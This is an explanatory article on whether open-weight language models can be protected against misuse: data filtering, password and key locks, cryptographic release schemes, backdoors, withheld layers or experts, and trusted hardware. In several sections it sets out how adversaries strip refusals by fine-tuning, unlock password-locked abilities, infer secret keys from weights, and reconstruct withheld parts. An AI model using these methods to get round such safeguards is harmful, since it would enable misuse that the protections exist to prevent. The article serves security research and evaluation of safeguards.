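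Their counterexample needs one weight. Suppose the earlier layers of a model turn each dangerous question into a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and the right answer happens to equal x. The last layer, or readout, multiplies x by a weight a:

output = a × x

The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every question and gives no information about the answer. The adversary then fine-tunes it on a single question, with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The error is ½ × (1 − a)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 takes a from 0 to 1. The model now answers that question correctly. It also answers −1 when x is −1, although the adversary never trained it on that question.

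Perfect filtering can produce the same model. If a starts at 0 and the developer trains only a separate weight on harmless data, the harmful dataset has no influence on the released weights, yet the adversary still recovers the ability in one step. Recovery is this fast because the harmless part of the model already provided x, and only the readout was missing.

Rosati and colleagues extend this to readouts with many weights. Setting all the weights to zero removes the information from the representation but doesn't change the slope of each output with respect to each weight, so training can change the representation as easily as before.

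The counterexample shows that having zero information about an ability doesn't guarantee, for every model, that recovering it will take more than one step. We can infer much less from it about how quickly a typical filtered model would recover. In a real model, x would stand for whatever understanding the model had built up from harmless text, which might still lack thousands of specific facts about a pathogen left out of its training data.

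One of their smaller experiments shows how much general training can contribute. They tested how quickly copies of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, could learn to tell world news from business news. A pretrained copy that had never been trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps. A copy that had been trained on it and then scrubbed took about 252, and one with random weights hadn't learned it after 1,000. However, sorting news is easy, and the pretrained copy was also much worse at recognising other kinds of news, so comparing it with the scrubbed copy isn't quite fair.

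A model's weights can also retain information about a harmful example without making the harmful ability quick to recover. Suppose a one-weight model sees a harmful example once, which moves its weight to 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the answer, and then sees three harmless examples that each halve the weight. The weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. Its sign still fully reveals the answer, but the model's output is close to zero, and an adversary must change the weight more to recover the ability than if the harmful example had come last.

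### The re-test of Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter, on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions in 293 updates. They repeated each run with three random orderings of the questions. They also tested a version of each model to which they had first applied a function-preserving change, which takes little effort and no data. They chose the change to speed up learning in the filtered model and slow it down in the unfiltered one.

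| Model | Final score on the training questions | Final score on 100 other questions | Typical number of updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The filtered model as released trailed by about ten points on the training questions, but the gap disappeared after the change. The slowed version of the unfiltered model took longer than the filtered one to reach 60%, even though its training data had included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply" a product of the form in which the weights were stored, and that filtering may add little or nothing.

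That claim is stronger than the results support. The matching scores, 69.3% and 68.9%, are for questions the models had just trained on, so they partly reflect memorising. On the 100 questions held back, the faster filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered one. With so few questions, a score can be off by about five points depending on which ones happened to be held back, and all three runs used the same 100. The gap may therefore have closed, or it may still be there.

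The paper also reports a sped-up version of the filtered model but not of the unfiltered one. An adversary can choose the fastest-learning version of a model, so a fair test would compare the fastest filtered model with the fastest unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model would also speed up, filtering may still slow the adversary down.

The test is also narrow, covering only one pair of models, one budget and one proxy for dangerous knowledge. The attack used exam questions, which have the drawback already described, and ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 used with scientific papers. It also used plain gradient descent, while most people use other training methods, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge would need their own analysis. They are more careful in their discussion than in their summary, limiting the conclusion to "these runs and budget" and describing the result as a limit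 on guarantees, not on the usefulness of filtering.

Even so, the re-test seriously weakens the original claim. A change that adds no knowledge shifted the final scores by about as much as the filter did, so a gap in learning speed can't by itself show that knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned that other kinds of tampering would probably work better than theirs, and that tests like theirs can only put a lower bound on the worst case. They also invited others to attack the models.

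Although the filtered model learned faster in the re-test, it still couldn't answer the questions until someone trained it on examples of them, so an adversary still needs data. Filtering may delay an adversary very little if a good dataset is already available, but learning faster doesn't help much if nobody has one. For a developer, the value of filtering therefore depends heavily on how hard the missing text is to collect.

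*DETER* (2026) examines whether a developer could use the text that a filter would discard to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject, so that protection would not depend only on the model's lack of knowledge.

### Which abilities can a developer leave out?

Filtering seems to work better against scientific knowledge than against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests don't depend on particular knowledge. They tested this on two models from another group, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had learned from text with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the ordinary one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. It was also considerably easier to manipulate by putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

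Biological models learn from sequences of DNA or protein instead of sentences, and filtering has been their developers' usual safeguard. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. The missing sequences are easy to filter because they are precise and easy to label, but many are in public databases, where an adversary could get them to retrain the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the tamper resistance of such models as untested and sets out to measure how much computing power it takes to restore what the filter removed.

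Hacking is probably the hardest ability to leave out. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and a model learns it from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. If a developer removed texts about attacks, the model might lack the details of particular exploits, but it would still have the general skill. The one-weight example shows how little further training may be needed once a model has learned everything except the last step from harmless data. If the developer removed the programming material too, few people would want to download the model.

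The filtering experiments don't settle whether a filter could remove security skills and keep programming ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology, Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and Shilov and colleagues removed biology and Spanish. These are largely bodies of knowledge that a labeller can recognise in text. Medicine and biology overlap a good deal, so it is encouraging that a filter could remove one and mostly keep the other. But security and programming share skills as well as vocabulary, and a filter that works on text may be unable to separate them.

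## Can an ability in public weights be locked with a secret key?

Leaving a subject out of a model keeps it from everyone, including vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to use it. The developer could give those people a second model, but would then have to train, store and distribute both. A lock would let one public file serve everybody. The model would behave as if it lacked the ability until someone supplied a key, which is secret information not included in the release. Researchers have built such locks for small models, but haven't proved that someone who has the weights can't break them.

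### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password that the user puts in front of a request. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed one for medical knowledge, using a string of ten random tokens as the key. They fine-tuned a model to prefer a full answer to medical questions when the string was present and a refusal when it was absent. They describe the key as a backdoor trigger, an unusual input that a model has learned to treat in a special way.

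If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a ten-token password has about 2^150 possible values, so nobody is going to guess it. But someone who has the weights doesn't need the password, because the medical knowledge is still in the model. The password only switches off the refusal, which fine-tuning can also do.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to unlock a hidden ability. They were studying a different problem: whether developers can find dangerous abilities that a model has but doesn't show. To create hidden abilities, they trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

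For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides less information to train on. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, including those locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, they could often recover the ability by rewarding the model for good answers.

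Recovery was less complete when the examples were often wrong, or when the model couldn't imitate them well. A password might therefore protect an ability slightly better if the adversary can neither demonstrate nor judge it. But unlocking one ability could also unlock others, so the adversary might not need examples of the dangerous one.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, attribute this weakness to the key being part of the prompt. In their design, called Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of which pieces of the model to swap with each other. An authorised user makes these swaps, which gives the model abilities that the public version lacks.

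Rearranging a model changes its output because the result depends on the order of the operations. Suppose the first layer adds 3 and the second doubles the result. An input of 1 gives (1 + 3) × 2 = 8. If we swap the layers, the same input gives 1 × 2 + 3 = 5, although the file still contains the same two operations.

The pieces in a Tiered Language Model are much smaller than layers. Most are neurons, each of which computes one total inside a layer and moves together with the weights leading into and out of it. The rest are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Each swap exchanges a piece in one layer with a piece of the same type in another. The swapped pieces hold about 5% of the model's weights.

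A developer can't do this to a finished model without damaging it. When El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to choose the key first and train the model to work in both arrangements:

1. Draw a random list of swaps.
2. Pretrain the model on ordinary text in both the public and the keyed arrangement. Adjust the movable weights only to improve the keyed arrangement, and adjust all the others to improve both.
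3. Freeze the other weights, then fine-tune the movable ones on the private data in the keyed arrangement.
4. During this fine-tuning, add a penalty for any change in what the public arrangement predicts on ordinary text.

The second step treats the weights unequally to protect the public model. The movable weights are in the wrong places in the public arrangement, and training doesn't adjust them to suit that arrangement, so the other weights have to compensate. As a result, the public arrangement no longer depends much on the movable weights when they change again in the third step.

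The last two steps together minimise

K + β × D

K is the keyed arrangement's error on the private data. D measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved since pretraining. The researchers set β to 0.1. A larger β keeps the public arrangement closer to its original behaviour but leaves the keyed one less room to learn.

This method is similar to selective gradient masking, which also directs an ability into a reserved set of weights. In gradient masking, the developer deletes those weights before release, but here they stay in the file with their pieces in the wrong places.

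Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation. El Feghali and colleagues found that they could train the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step with little loss, cutting the extra computation to about 5%. Their smaller model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to predict public text equally well.

### Spanish, instructions and invented biographies

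They pretrained two models on English web pages, one with 180 million weights and one with 650 million, and then tried locking different abilities in them.

| Model | Private data | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million | 4 billion tokens of Spanish | Spanish improves steadily, English stays stable | No improvement in Spanish |
| 650 million | Instructions with good answers | Wins over 85% of comparisons | Wins about 15% |
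| 180 million | 400 invented biographies | Recalls all the facts | Recalls none |

In the second test, another language model judged how well each arrangement followed instructions. Both win rates began at around 50%, and the final figures add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two arrangements with each other. If so, the public arrangement's 15% shows only that the keyed one became better than it, not that the public one got worse.

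Each biography gave a person's age, profession, hobby and salary, and the model had to complete the fourth fact from the other three. The researchers had invented the people, so the model could hardly have known the answers from anywhere else. This made it a good test of whether locked facts leak into the public model, and none did. The researchers also built a 180-million-weight model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, in which each higher level of access included the lower ones.

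All of these are harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, which El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't test in models this small. They also warn that the two arrangements may interfere with each other differently in larger models.

In its most compact form, the key would take up about 6 kilobytes for the smaller model, 13 for the larger one and 266 for a model with 100 billion weights. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that adds an ability to a model, would take up about 3 megabytes for the smaller model. The researchers present the key's small size as an advantage, and it does make keys easier to distribute. But the larger model's 13-kilobyte key consists of random swaps and contains no Spanish, so everything that model learned from 4 billion tokens of Spanish must be in the file that anyone can download.

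A developer could instead leave the ability out of the public model and send trusted users an adapter, so the release would contain nothing for an adversary to unscramble. El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are bulky, make it harder to run a model for many users, and keep part of the model from researchers who want to study it. Those are real drawbacks, but an adapter of a few megabytes is easy to send, and it seems the safer choice for a dangerous ability.

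### Attacks with half the facts or part of the key

El Feghali and colleagues tested their own lock against several kinds of attack. In one test, an adversary has half of the 400 biographies and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them to try to unlock the rest, much as a few examples had unlocked the password models. The researchers compared an ordinary model, a tiered model with no earlier training on the biographies, and the tiered model that had memorised all of them in its keyed arrangement. All three quickly learned the half they were trained on, but none recalled any facts from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data.

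This is a good comparison because it measures how much more the locked model helps an adversary than a model without the ability would. But invented facts are unrelated, so learning one person's salary doesn't help with another's. The parts of a language or a science are more connected, so training on some of them might bring back more of the rest. The equivalent test for Spanish would be whether the locked model learns it from outside text faster than a model never trained on Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues ran their attacks only on the biographies, so we don't know how a locked language or science would do.

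The researchers also tested what happens when an adversary knows part of the key. They applied random subsets of the swaps, 100 at each size, and the model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were in place. Knowing 85% of the key was hardly better than knowing 5%. A developer would want this, because an adversary working out the swaps one by one would see little improvement in recall until the work was nearly done.

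However, this test counted only correct words. A model can give the right word a higher probability without yet ranking it first, and an adversary who measured the model's error instead might notice. The adversary may not even need private data to check a guess, because joint pretraining also made the keyed arrangement good at ordinary English. Someone who had 90% of the smaller model's key would probably keep searching, since only 88 of its 880 swaps would be left to find.

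Someone with the weights can also infer part of the key. After private fine-tuning, the movable neurons tend to have smaller weights than the others. A simple detector that ranks pieces by the size of their weights, given the number to pick, gets about 54% of its picks right. Random picks would do far worse, because the movable pieces hold only about 5% of the weights. The detector does not show where each piece belongs, which is harder to find. The signal was weaker in the model with three keys, where the best combined detector got 41% of its picks right.

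El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no cryptographic proof and didn't try a structured search for the swaps, an analysis of the model's internal activations, or an attack that combines several clues. Their results show that the lock survives simple attacks by its own designers, which was also true of TAR.

### SpanKey

Moving the key out of the prompt isn't enough by itself. In *SpanKey*, Yan (2026) describes a smaller design in which the key is a signal that the operator feeds into the model's internal activations while it runs. For each request, the operator produces the signal by mixing the rows of a secret table of numbers in random proportions. Yan trained networks to work normally with signals from the table and to output an extra "reject" answer for any other signal.

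The reject answer was necessary. When Yan trained an image classifier only with correct keys, it learned to ignore them and was 90.4% accurate with a correct key and 90.1% accurate with a wrong one. When Yan added the reject answer, the classifier was 90.3% accurate with a correct key and rejected every image when the key was wrong.

But an adversary with the weights and a little data could remove the lock. Yan took a locked network that recognises handwritten digits and retrained it without the key on 50 labelled images. Its accuracy returned to 97.9%, while a new network trained on the same images reached only 64.8%, because the locked network already had almost everything it needed to recognise digits. If the secret table leaks, any mixture of its rows will also unlock the network. Yan makes no cryptographic claim and says the design fails once an adversary has the weights and a small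 amount of labelled data, and the weights of an open-weight model are available from the start.

### Why a long key isn't proof of security

The number of possible keys can make a lock look much stronger than it is. There are about 2^525 ways to put 100 items in order, while the encryption keys in everyday use have at most 2^256 possible values. If a model has N movable places and the key contains k swaps, the number of keys is

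N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!)

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With four places and one swap, this gives 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6, one for each pair. El Feghali and colleagues apply the formula to neurons and attention heads separately. For their smaller model, the total comes to about 2^48,000.

Nobody could try that many keys, but an adversary may not need to. A simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2^88 possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper. They guess that the most common symbol stands for E, look for short words, and work out the letters a few at a time.

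The size of the movable neurons is one such clue. If an adversary could identify exactly which neurons had moved, there would be about 2^8,200 ways to pair them up. That is still far too many to try, but a single clue would have removed more than four-fifths of the key's length without testing any keys. The formula also overstates how many different models the keys produce. A great many keys give the same result because the output depends on which layer each neuron ends up in, not on its position within that layer.

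An adversary can also search by optimisation, as training does. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, but gradient descent finds a good one by following the slopes of the error. A similar search could find a list of swaps only if a nearly right arrangement scores better than a completely wrong one. The test with partial keys is some evidence that it doesn't, at least when the adversary measures recall.

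*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows, in a related problem, that the number of possible arrangements matters little when an attacker can recognise one that makes sense. A language model keeps temporary data about the text it has already processed, and a defence called KV-Cloak transforms and shuffles that data with a secret key to prevent anyone from reconstructing the text. In one test, the researchers identified all 359,936 tokens, then used a language model to put them back in order in blocks of 16. A block has about 21 trillion possible orders, but the search kept only the 16 most promising partial sequences at each stage. It didn't restore the order perfectly, but it recovered much of the meaning. The attack was on private text, not a locked ability, and it needed separate calibration for each secret configuration.

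### Defining a secure release

To show that a system is secure, cryptographers normally define a game that specifies exactly what the adversary receives and what counts as winning, then try to prove that no efficient adversary can win more than a negligible part of the time. They don't normally rely on the number of possible keys. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) defined such games in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* for schemes that publish a transformed version of a model's weights. The transformed version must give the same answers as the original, within a small tolerance, while keeping something back.

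| Game | What the adversary receives | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The released version | By producing weights very close to the originals |
| Efficient inference | The released version and an input | By finding the right output at less cost than running the released version |
| Indistinguishability | Two original models and the released version of one | By telling which original it came from |

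An adversary who can recover the weights with little computation can also win the other two games, one by running the recovered model at full speed and the other by comparing it with the two originals. A scheme that is secure in either of those games must therefore also resist weight recovery.

Yang and colleagues then tested a published scheme called TaylorMLP. It replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a series that approximates the same calculation. Its designers wanted to let people run the model at home, up to eight times more slowly than the original, without revealing the original weights. They also claimed that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the released version.

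The scheme was weak because its coefficients contained each hidden weight several times, combined in different ways with the same second unknown. For example, if someone publishes w × u = 6 and w × u² = 12, anyone can work out that u is 2 and w is 3. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the transformed weights in six models with up to 13 billion weights, each to within 1% of its true value. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer and cost about $0.22. TaylorMLP's designers had measured its accuracy and speed, but they had not defined what it would mean for the scheme to be secure, so they could not prove that it was.

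These games protect the developer's property but do little to protect the public. A scheme that gives everyone the same answers as the original model also gives them its harmful answers. Locking an ability needs a different game, in which the adversary receives either the locked release or a model trained in the same way without the private data. The lock is secure if no feasible method extracts more of the ability from the locked release than from the other model. The biography test is one round of this game against one adversary, but a proof of security would have to cover every feasible method.

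Yang and colleagues also want designers to attack their own schemes before release, because a proof may leave out some feature of the real system.

### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers have also studied a much more ambitious lock, called obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how it works inside. If a developer could obfuscate a model completely, premise 3 would still be true but of little use to an adversary, who could change any part of the file without knowing which change would help.

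In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program as opaque as one running on somebody else's server, which people can study only by trying inputs. Their proof uses a specially built program with two parts. One part outputs a secret number when it receives a secret password, and 0 otherwise. The other part takes a program as its input, runs it on the password, and reveals the secret if the right number comes out. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never find the password, but someone who has the code can get the secret by feeding the first part to the second, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them both.

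The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it may still be possible to obfuscate particular programs. For example, under standard assumptions, cryptographers can hide the password inside a simple password check. The theorem doesn't show that a secure lock for language models is impossible, because they aren't designed to reveal their secrets as Barak and colleagues' program is. To show that a lock is secure, a developer would need an argument specific to language models.

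The theorem leaves open a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs of the same size that always give the same output, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. After one of them is obfuscated, no efficient method can tell which it was. This doesn't directly guarantee that any secret stays hidden, but combined with other cryptographic tools it lets people hide keys inside programs. In principle, a developer might use it to build a model whose locked ability nobody could reach without the key.

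Obfuscating a large model would take too much computation to be practical today. The known methods generally replace circuits of single-bit operations with far larger cryptographic calculations, and researchers have run these methods only on very small programs. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion multiplications and additions to process one token, each made up of many single-bit operations. Yang and colleagues point out that even the established methods for computing on encrypted data, which are designed to do much less than obfuscation, need orders of magnitude more computation than running a model normally.

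An obfuscated model would also lose much of what makes open weights useful, since people could run it but couldn't adapt or study it.

### Behaviour that inspection doesn't reveal

Cryptography can already hide some kinds of behaviour in a network. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that changes its decision when an input is altered slightly in a secret way. They also defined two standards of secrecy, summarised in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025). A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by trying inputs, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even with the weights, architecture and training data.

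Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works with any classifier. It adds a circuit that checks for a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify. When an input contains a valid signature, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Reading the circuit doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

Ngo and colleagues turned this into a form of access control, in which a network gives its real predictions only to users with a valid signature. Their proofs for this use assume an adversary who can send inputs but can't open the model. In a downloaded model, the classifier and the signature check would be in the same file, so the holder could delete the check and wouldn't need to forge a signature.

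White-box undetectability is much closer to what a lock needs. If no efficient test could distinguish a locked model from one that had never learned the ability, then no efficient method could extract the ability from the locked model but fail on the other, because running the method would be such a test. The lock would therefore be secure in the game for locked abilities.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues met the white-box standard only for simple networks that rely on random numbers drawn before training, and they hid the backdoor in those numbers. They showed that a network can contain a trigger that nobody can find, but not how to make a body of knowledge accessible only with that trigger, or how to do either with the training that language models need. Tiered Language Models don't meet the standard because private fine-tuning leaves a visible mark on the weights.

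Hiding a behaviour also doesn't make it permanent. If a developer hid a refusal this way, an adversary might overwrite it with further training without ever finding it. The result is mostly bad news for people who download models, because whoever trained a model could have planted harmful behaviour that a careful inspection would miss.

### Leaked keys and outside data

A key can protect an ability, but it can't stop people from removing the refusals in the public arrangement and using whatever abilities it has. The developer therefore has to decide what to lock before pretraining, and can lock only what the public can do without. For example, a lock doesn't solve the problem of hacking if the public model must still be good at programming. Refusals in the keyed arrangement are no safer, since an authorised user has all the weights and can alter them.

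The developer also can't revoke a leaked key. A Tiered Language Model's key will open every copy of that release for as long as copies exist. Everyone with the same level of access has the same key, and it is small enough to paste into an email. An authorised user could also publish the rearranged weights, which anyone could then use without a key. Using several keys limits the damage, because a leaked key for a lower level doesn't open the higher ones. The developer can choose a new key for the next model, but has to pretrain that model from scratch. A device that applied the key without revealing it would make leaks less likely, but the protection would then depend on the device.

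Every extra person with access makes a leak more likely, so a lock works best for a small group. But a small group is also the easiest to serve with an adapter or a hosted model, so a key is the best option in fairly few cases. The strongest case is probably a hospital or laboratory that can't send its data to anyone outside and wants to run the same model as everybody else.

Finally, as with data filtering, an adversary can teach the public model the missing ability from outside data. El Feghali and colleagues took the Spanish text for their private fine-tuning from FineWeb2, a public dataset, so anyone could use that dataset to train the public model in Spanish without the key.

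## What changes when controls sit outside the weights?

A control outside the weights stops an adversary only if it runs somewhere they can't interfere with or depends on something they don't have. For example, a developer can run a content filter on its own server or publish it alongside the weights. If the filter runs on the server, a user whose request is blocked can only reword it, but anyone who downloads the filter can switch it off. A developer can also keep part of the computation on a server or seal it inside a device, which meets the first condition. A secret list of swaps meets the second until somebody leaks it.

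### Filters that come with the download

Many filters are themselves small language models, known as guard models. They check a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, users can "trivially" disable such safeguards. Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of open technical problems for the same reason, though they still think publishing them with a model can be very valuable.

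Filters are mostly useful for people who aren't trying to get round them. The UK AI Security Institute recommends them against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a ready-made part for developers building products. Suppose a company builds a homework helper from an open-weight model and its guard model, and runs both on its own servers. The company could switch the guard off but has no reason to. The pupils can't, so for them the filter works as it would in a closed model. An adversary will instead download the model and run it without the guard.

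### A request to a hosted model

When someone asks a hosted model about a pathogen, the question goes to the developer's server, where a filter may block it. Otherwise the model generates an answer, a second filter may check it, and the server sends back text. In the toy model, the developer holds both the ability c and the refusal g, and the user sees only the output, c × (1 − g). Premise 1 is false because the developer hasn't released any files.

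Hosting is already the normal way to sell access to closed models, but users have to show the developer their requests. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) cites restrictions at JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs as evidence that this has discouraged regulated industries from using hosted models.

Cryptography can hide a request from the server that answers it, but then the developer can't check the request for misuse. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) acknowledges this problem and suggests that users could attach a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden request meets some criterion. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The user's computer would have to do extra work, and somebody would have to express "not harmful" in a form the proof can check, which seems very difficult.

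### Keeping back some of the layers

A developer can also split a model, publishing part of it and keeping the rest. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a "semi-open" version for customers who want to run a model on their own premises. The vendor secures a few of the layers nearest the input and leaves the others open. The secured layers turn a request into lists of numbers, and the customer's open layers turn those numbers into an answer. Securing more layers protects the model better but leaves the customer less to adapt. Huang and colleagues report that, in tests on five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights, their method balanced protection and adaptability better than earlier methods did.

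*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) divides the model much less evenly. The user's machine runs only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. This layer runs inside a protected part of the processor, and the system replaces sensitive tokens with similar ones before anything leaves the machine. These measures give the user some privacy, but all the other layers run on remote servers, so the user holds very little of the model.

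Both designs aim to protect users' data and the vendor's property, which is a different problem from preventing misuse. A customer of the semi-open model could fine-tune the open layers to comply with harmful requests. The design is meant to allow fine-tuning, and this may well be enough to remove the refusals, since the secured layers will still supply the same numbers as before. In the toy model, the vendor has kept part of c but given away g. Withholding layers stops people who have no access to them, but a customer with access can still tamper with the rest.

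If the bottom layers run on the vendor's server, the vendor can at least read each request, filter it and close the customer's account. The vendor can't do any of this when those layers run in a sealed box in the customer's building, and the customer is then about as free to remove refusals as someone with an ordinary open-weight model.

### Keeping back a module

Layers are an awkward unit to withhold, because every request needs all of them. A developer might prefer to withhold only the part that handles a dangerous subject. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model with parts that people can add or leave out. Each of its layers contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them will process a token. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

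output = p₁ × expert₁(x) + p₂ × expert₂(x) + …

where x is the list of numbers for the token and the p's are the weights that the router gives to the experts it has chosen.

The developer first trains an ordinary public model. Anyone with private data can then make an expert as follows:

1. Copy the blocks of the public model that will become the new expert.
2. Freeze the public model, so that training can't change it.
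3. Train the copy on the private data alongside the frozen original.
4. Contribute the trained expert and its entry in the router, but not the data.

Each expert learns to work with the same frozen model, so the experts also work reasonably well with each other. Shi and colleagues started from a public model with 7 billion weights and added seven experts, for subjects such as maths, code and news. The combined model had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active for any one token. The average score on two maths tests rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and on four coding tests from 1.1 to 17.2. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged.

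FlexOlmo's developers designed it for organisations, such as hospitals, that can't share their data, and they published the complete model. But another developer could use the same structure to release the public model and withhold an expert module trained on, say, virology. The release would then be structurally incomplete for anyone without access to that module.

If the developer ran the expert on its server, a trusted user's computer would have to contact the server at every layer where the router chose that expert. FlexOlmo has 32 layers, so one token could need 32 exchanges. At 20 milliseconds each, those would take 0.64 seconds per token, or about a minute for a 100-token answer. Running the whole expanded model on the server would probably make more sense.

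Withholding an expert also has the same limit as data filtering, because an adversary can train a replacement from the public model, just as the data owners trained the original. Shi and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for each expert, a twentieth of what they used for the public model, and an adversary interested in one narrow subject might need far fewer. The other experts may also have learned some of the withheld subject from their own data.

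### Working out the missing part from its answers

An adversary who can use a withheld part may be able to reconstruct it. In the toy model, where c = k × w and the developer withholds k, suppose the developer's server multiplies any number a user sends by k. A user who sends 2 and receives 10 knows that k is 5. If a withheld layer only multiplied 4,096 inputs by weights and added up the products to give 4,096 outputs, 4,096 well-chosen queries would determine all 16.8 million weights.

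Real layers also apply fixed rules that make exact recovery harder, but an adversary only needs a replacement that behaves similarly. They can train one on the original layer's inputs and outputs, which is distillation applied to part of a model. This can be easier with a split model than with a hosted one, because a withheld layer has to return thousands of fairly precise numbers per token for the open layers to work, while a hosted model returns text.

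*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats reconstructing a model from its outputs as an unsolved problem, even when hardware keeps the weights perfectly secret. It suggests returning less information with each answer, adding noise, and watching for query patterns that look like an attempt to copy the model. The operator of a hosted model can do all three fairly easily. In a split model, the first two would make legitimate users' answers worse.

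### Encrypted weights on the user's machine

Encryption can give people the whole file without letting them read it. *SECNEURON* (2025) presents a system that encrypts a model's neurons so that each user can activate only the tasks they have a licence for. A phone could switch to a child mode, for example, by exchanging keys instead of downloading another model. Someone without the key to a task has only encrypted numbers for the neurons that task needs. But a licensed user's computer must decrypt those neurons to run them, and the owner of an ordinary computer can then copy them.

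A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove what it is running. The proof is called attestation. A developer could use it to control who runs a model:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key that software can't read.
2. When the protected environment starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software inside it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
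3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint belongs to approved software.
5. The developer sends the key for decrypting the weights, in a form that only that device can open.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes an arrangement like this for distributing models to local devices, in which the decrypted weights are loaded directly into the running program and never written to disk. The model would then answer a user's question inside the protected environment, without the question leaving the building.

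Encrypting the weights defeats the argument about public weights differently from data filtering. The holder has every weight, including those behind the dangerous ability, but premise 1 fails because the encrypted file can't compute anything by itself. Premise 3 also fails because the developer won't send the key to altered software. The approved software can also include a guard model that the user can't switch off.

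Companies already sell this hardware, mainly to protect work on rented computers. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), it can hide both a customer's prompts and a developer's weights from the company that runs the machines. Gekker and colleagues expect it to also let developers run closed models on customers' own servers.

The slowdown is usually tolerable. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that the protection reduced the amount of text an Nvidia H100 chip could process by 4% to 8%, and by less when the chip handled longer requests or more of them at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% longer for a model with 7 billion weights and 27% to 30% longer for one with 30 billion. For Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a loss of 1% to 3% with well-chosen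 settings and 30% to 40% with standard ones in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so an independent test of the 1% to 3% figure would be useful.

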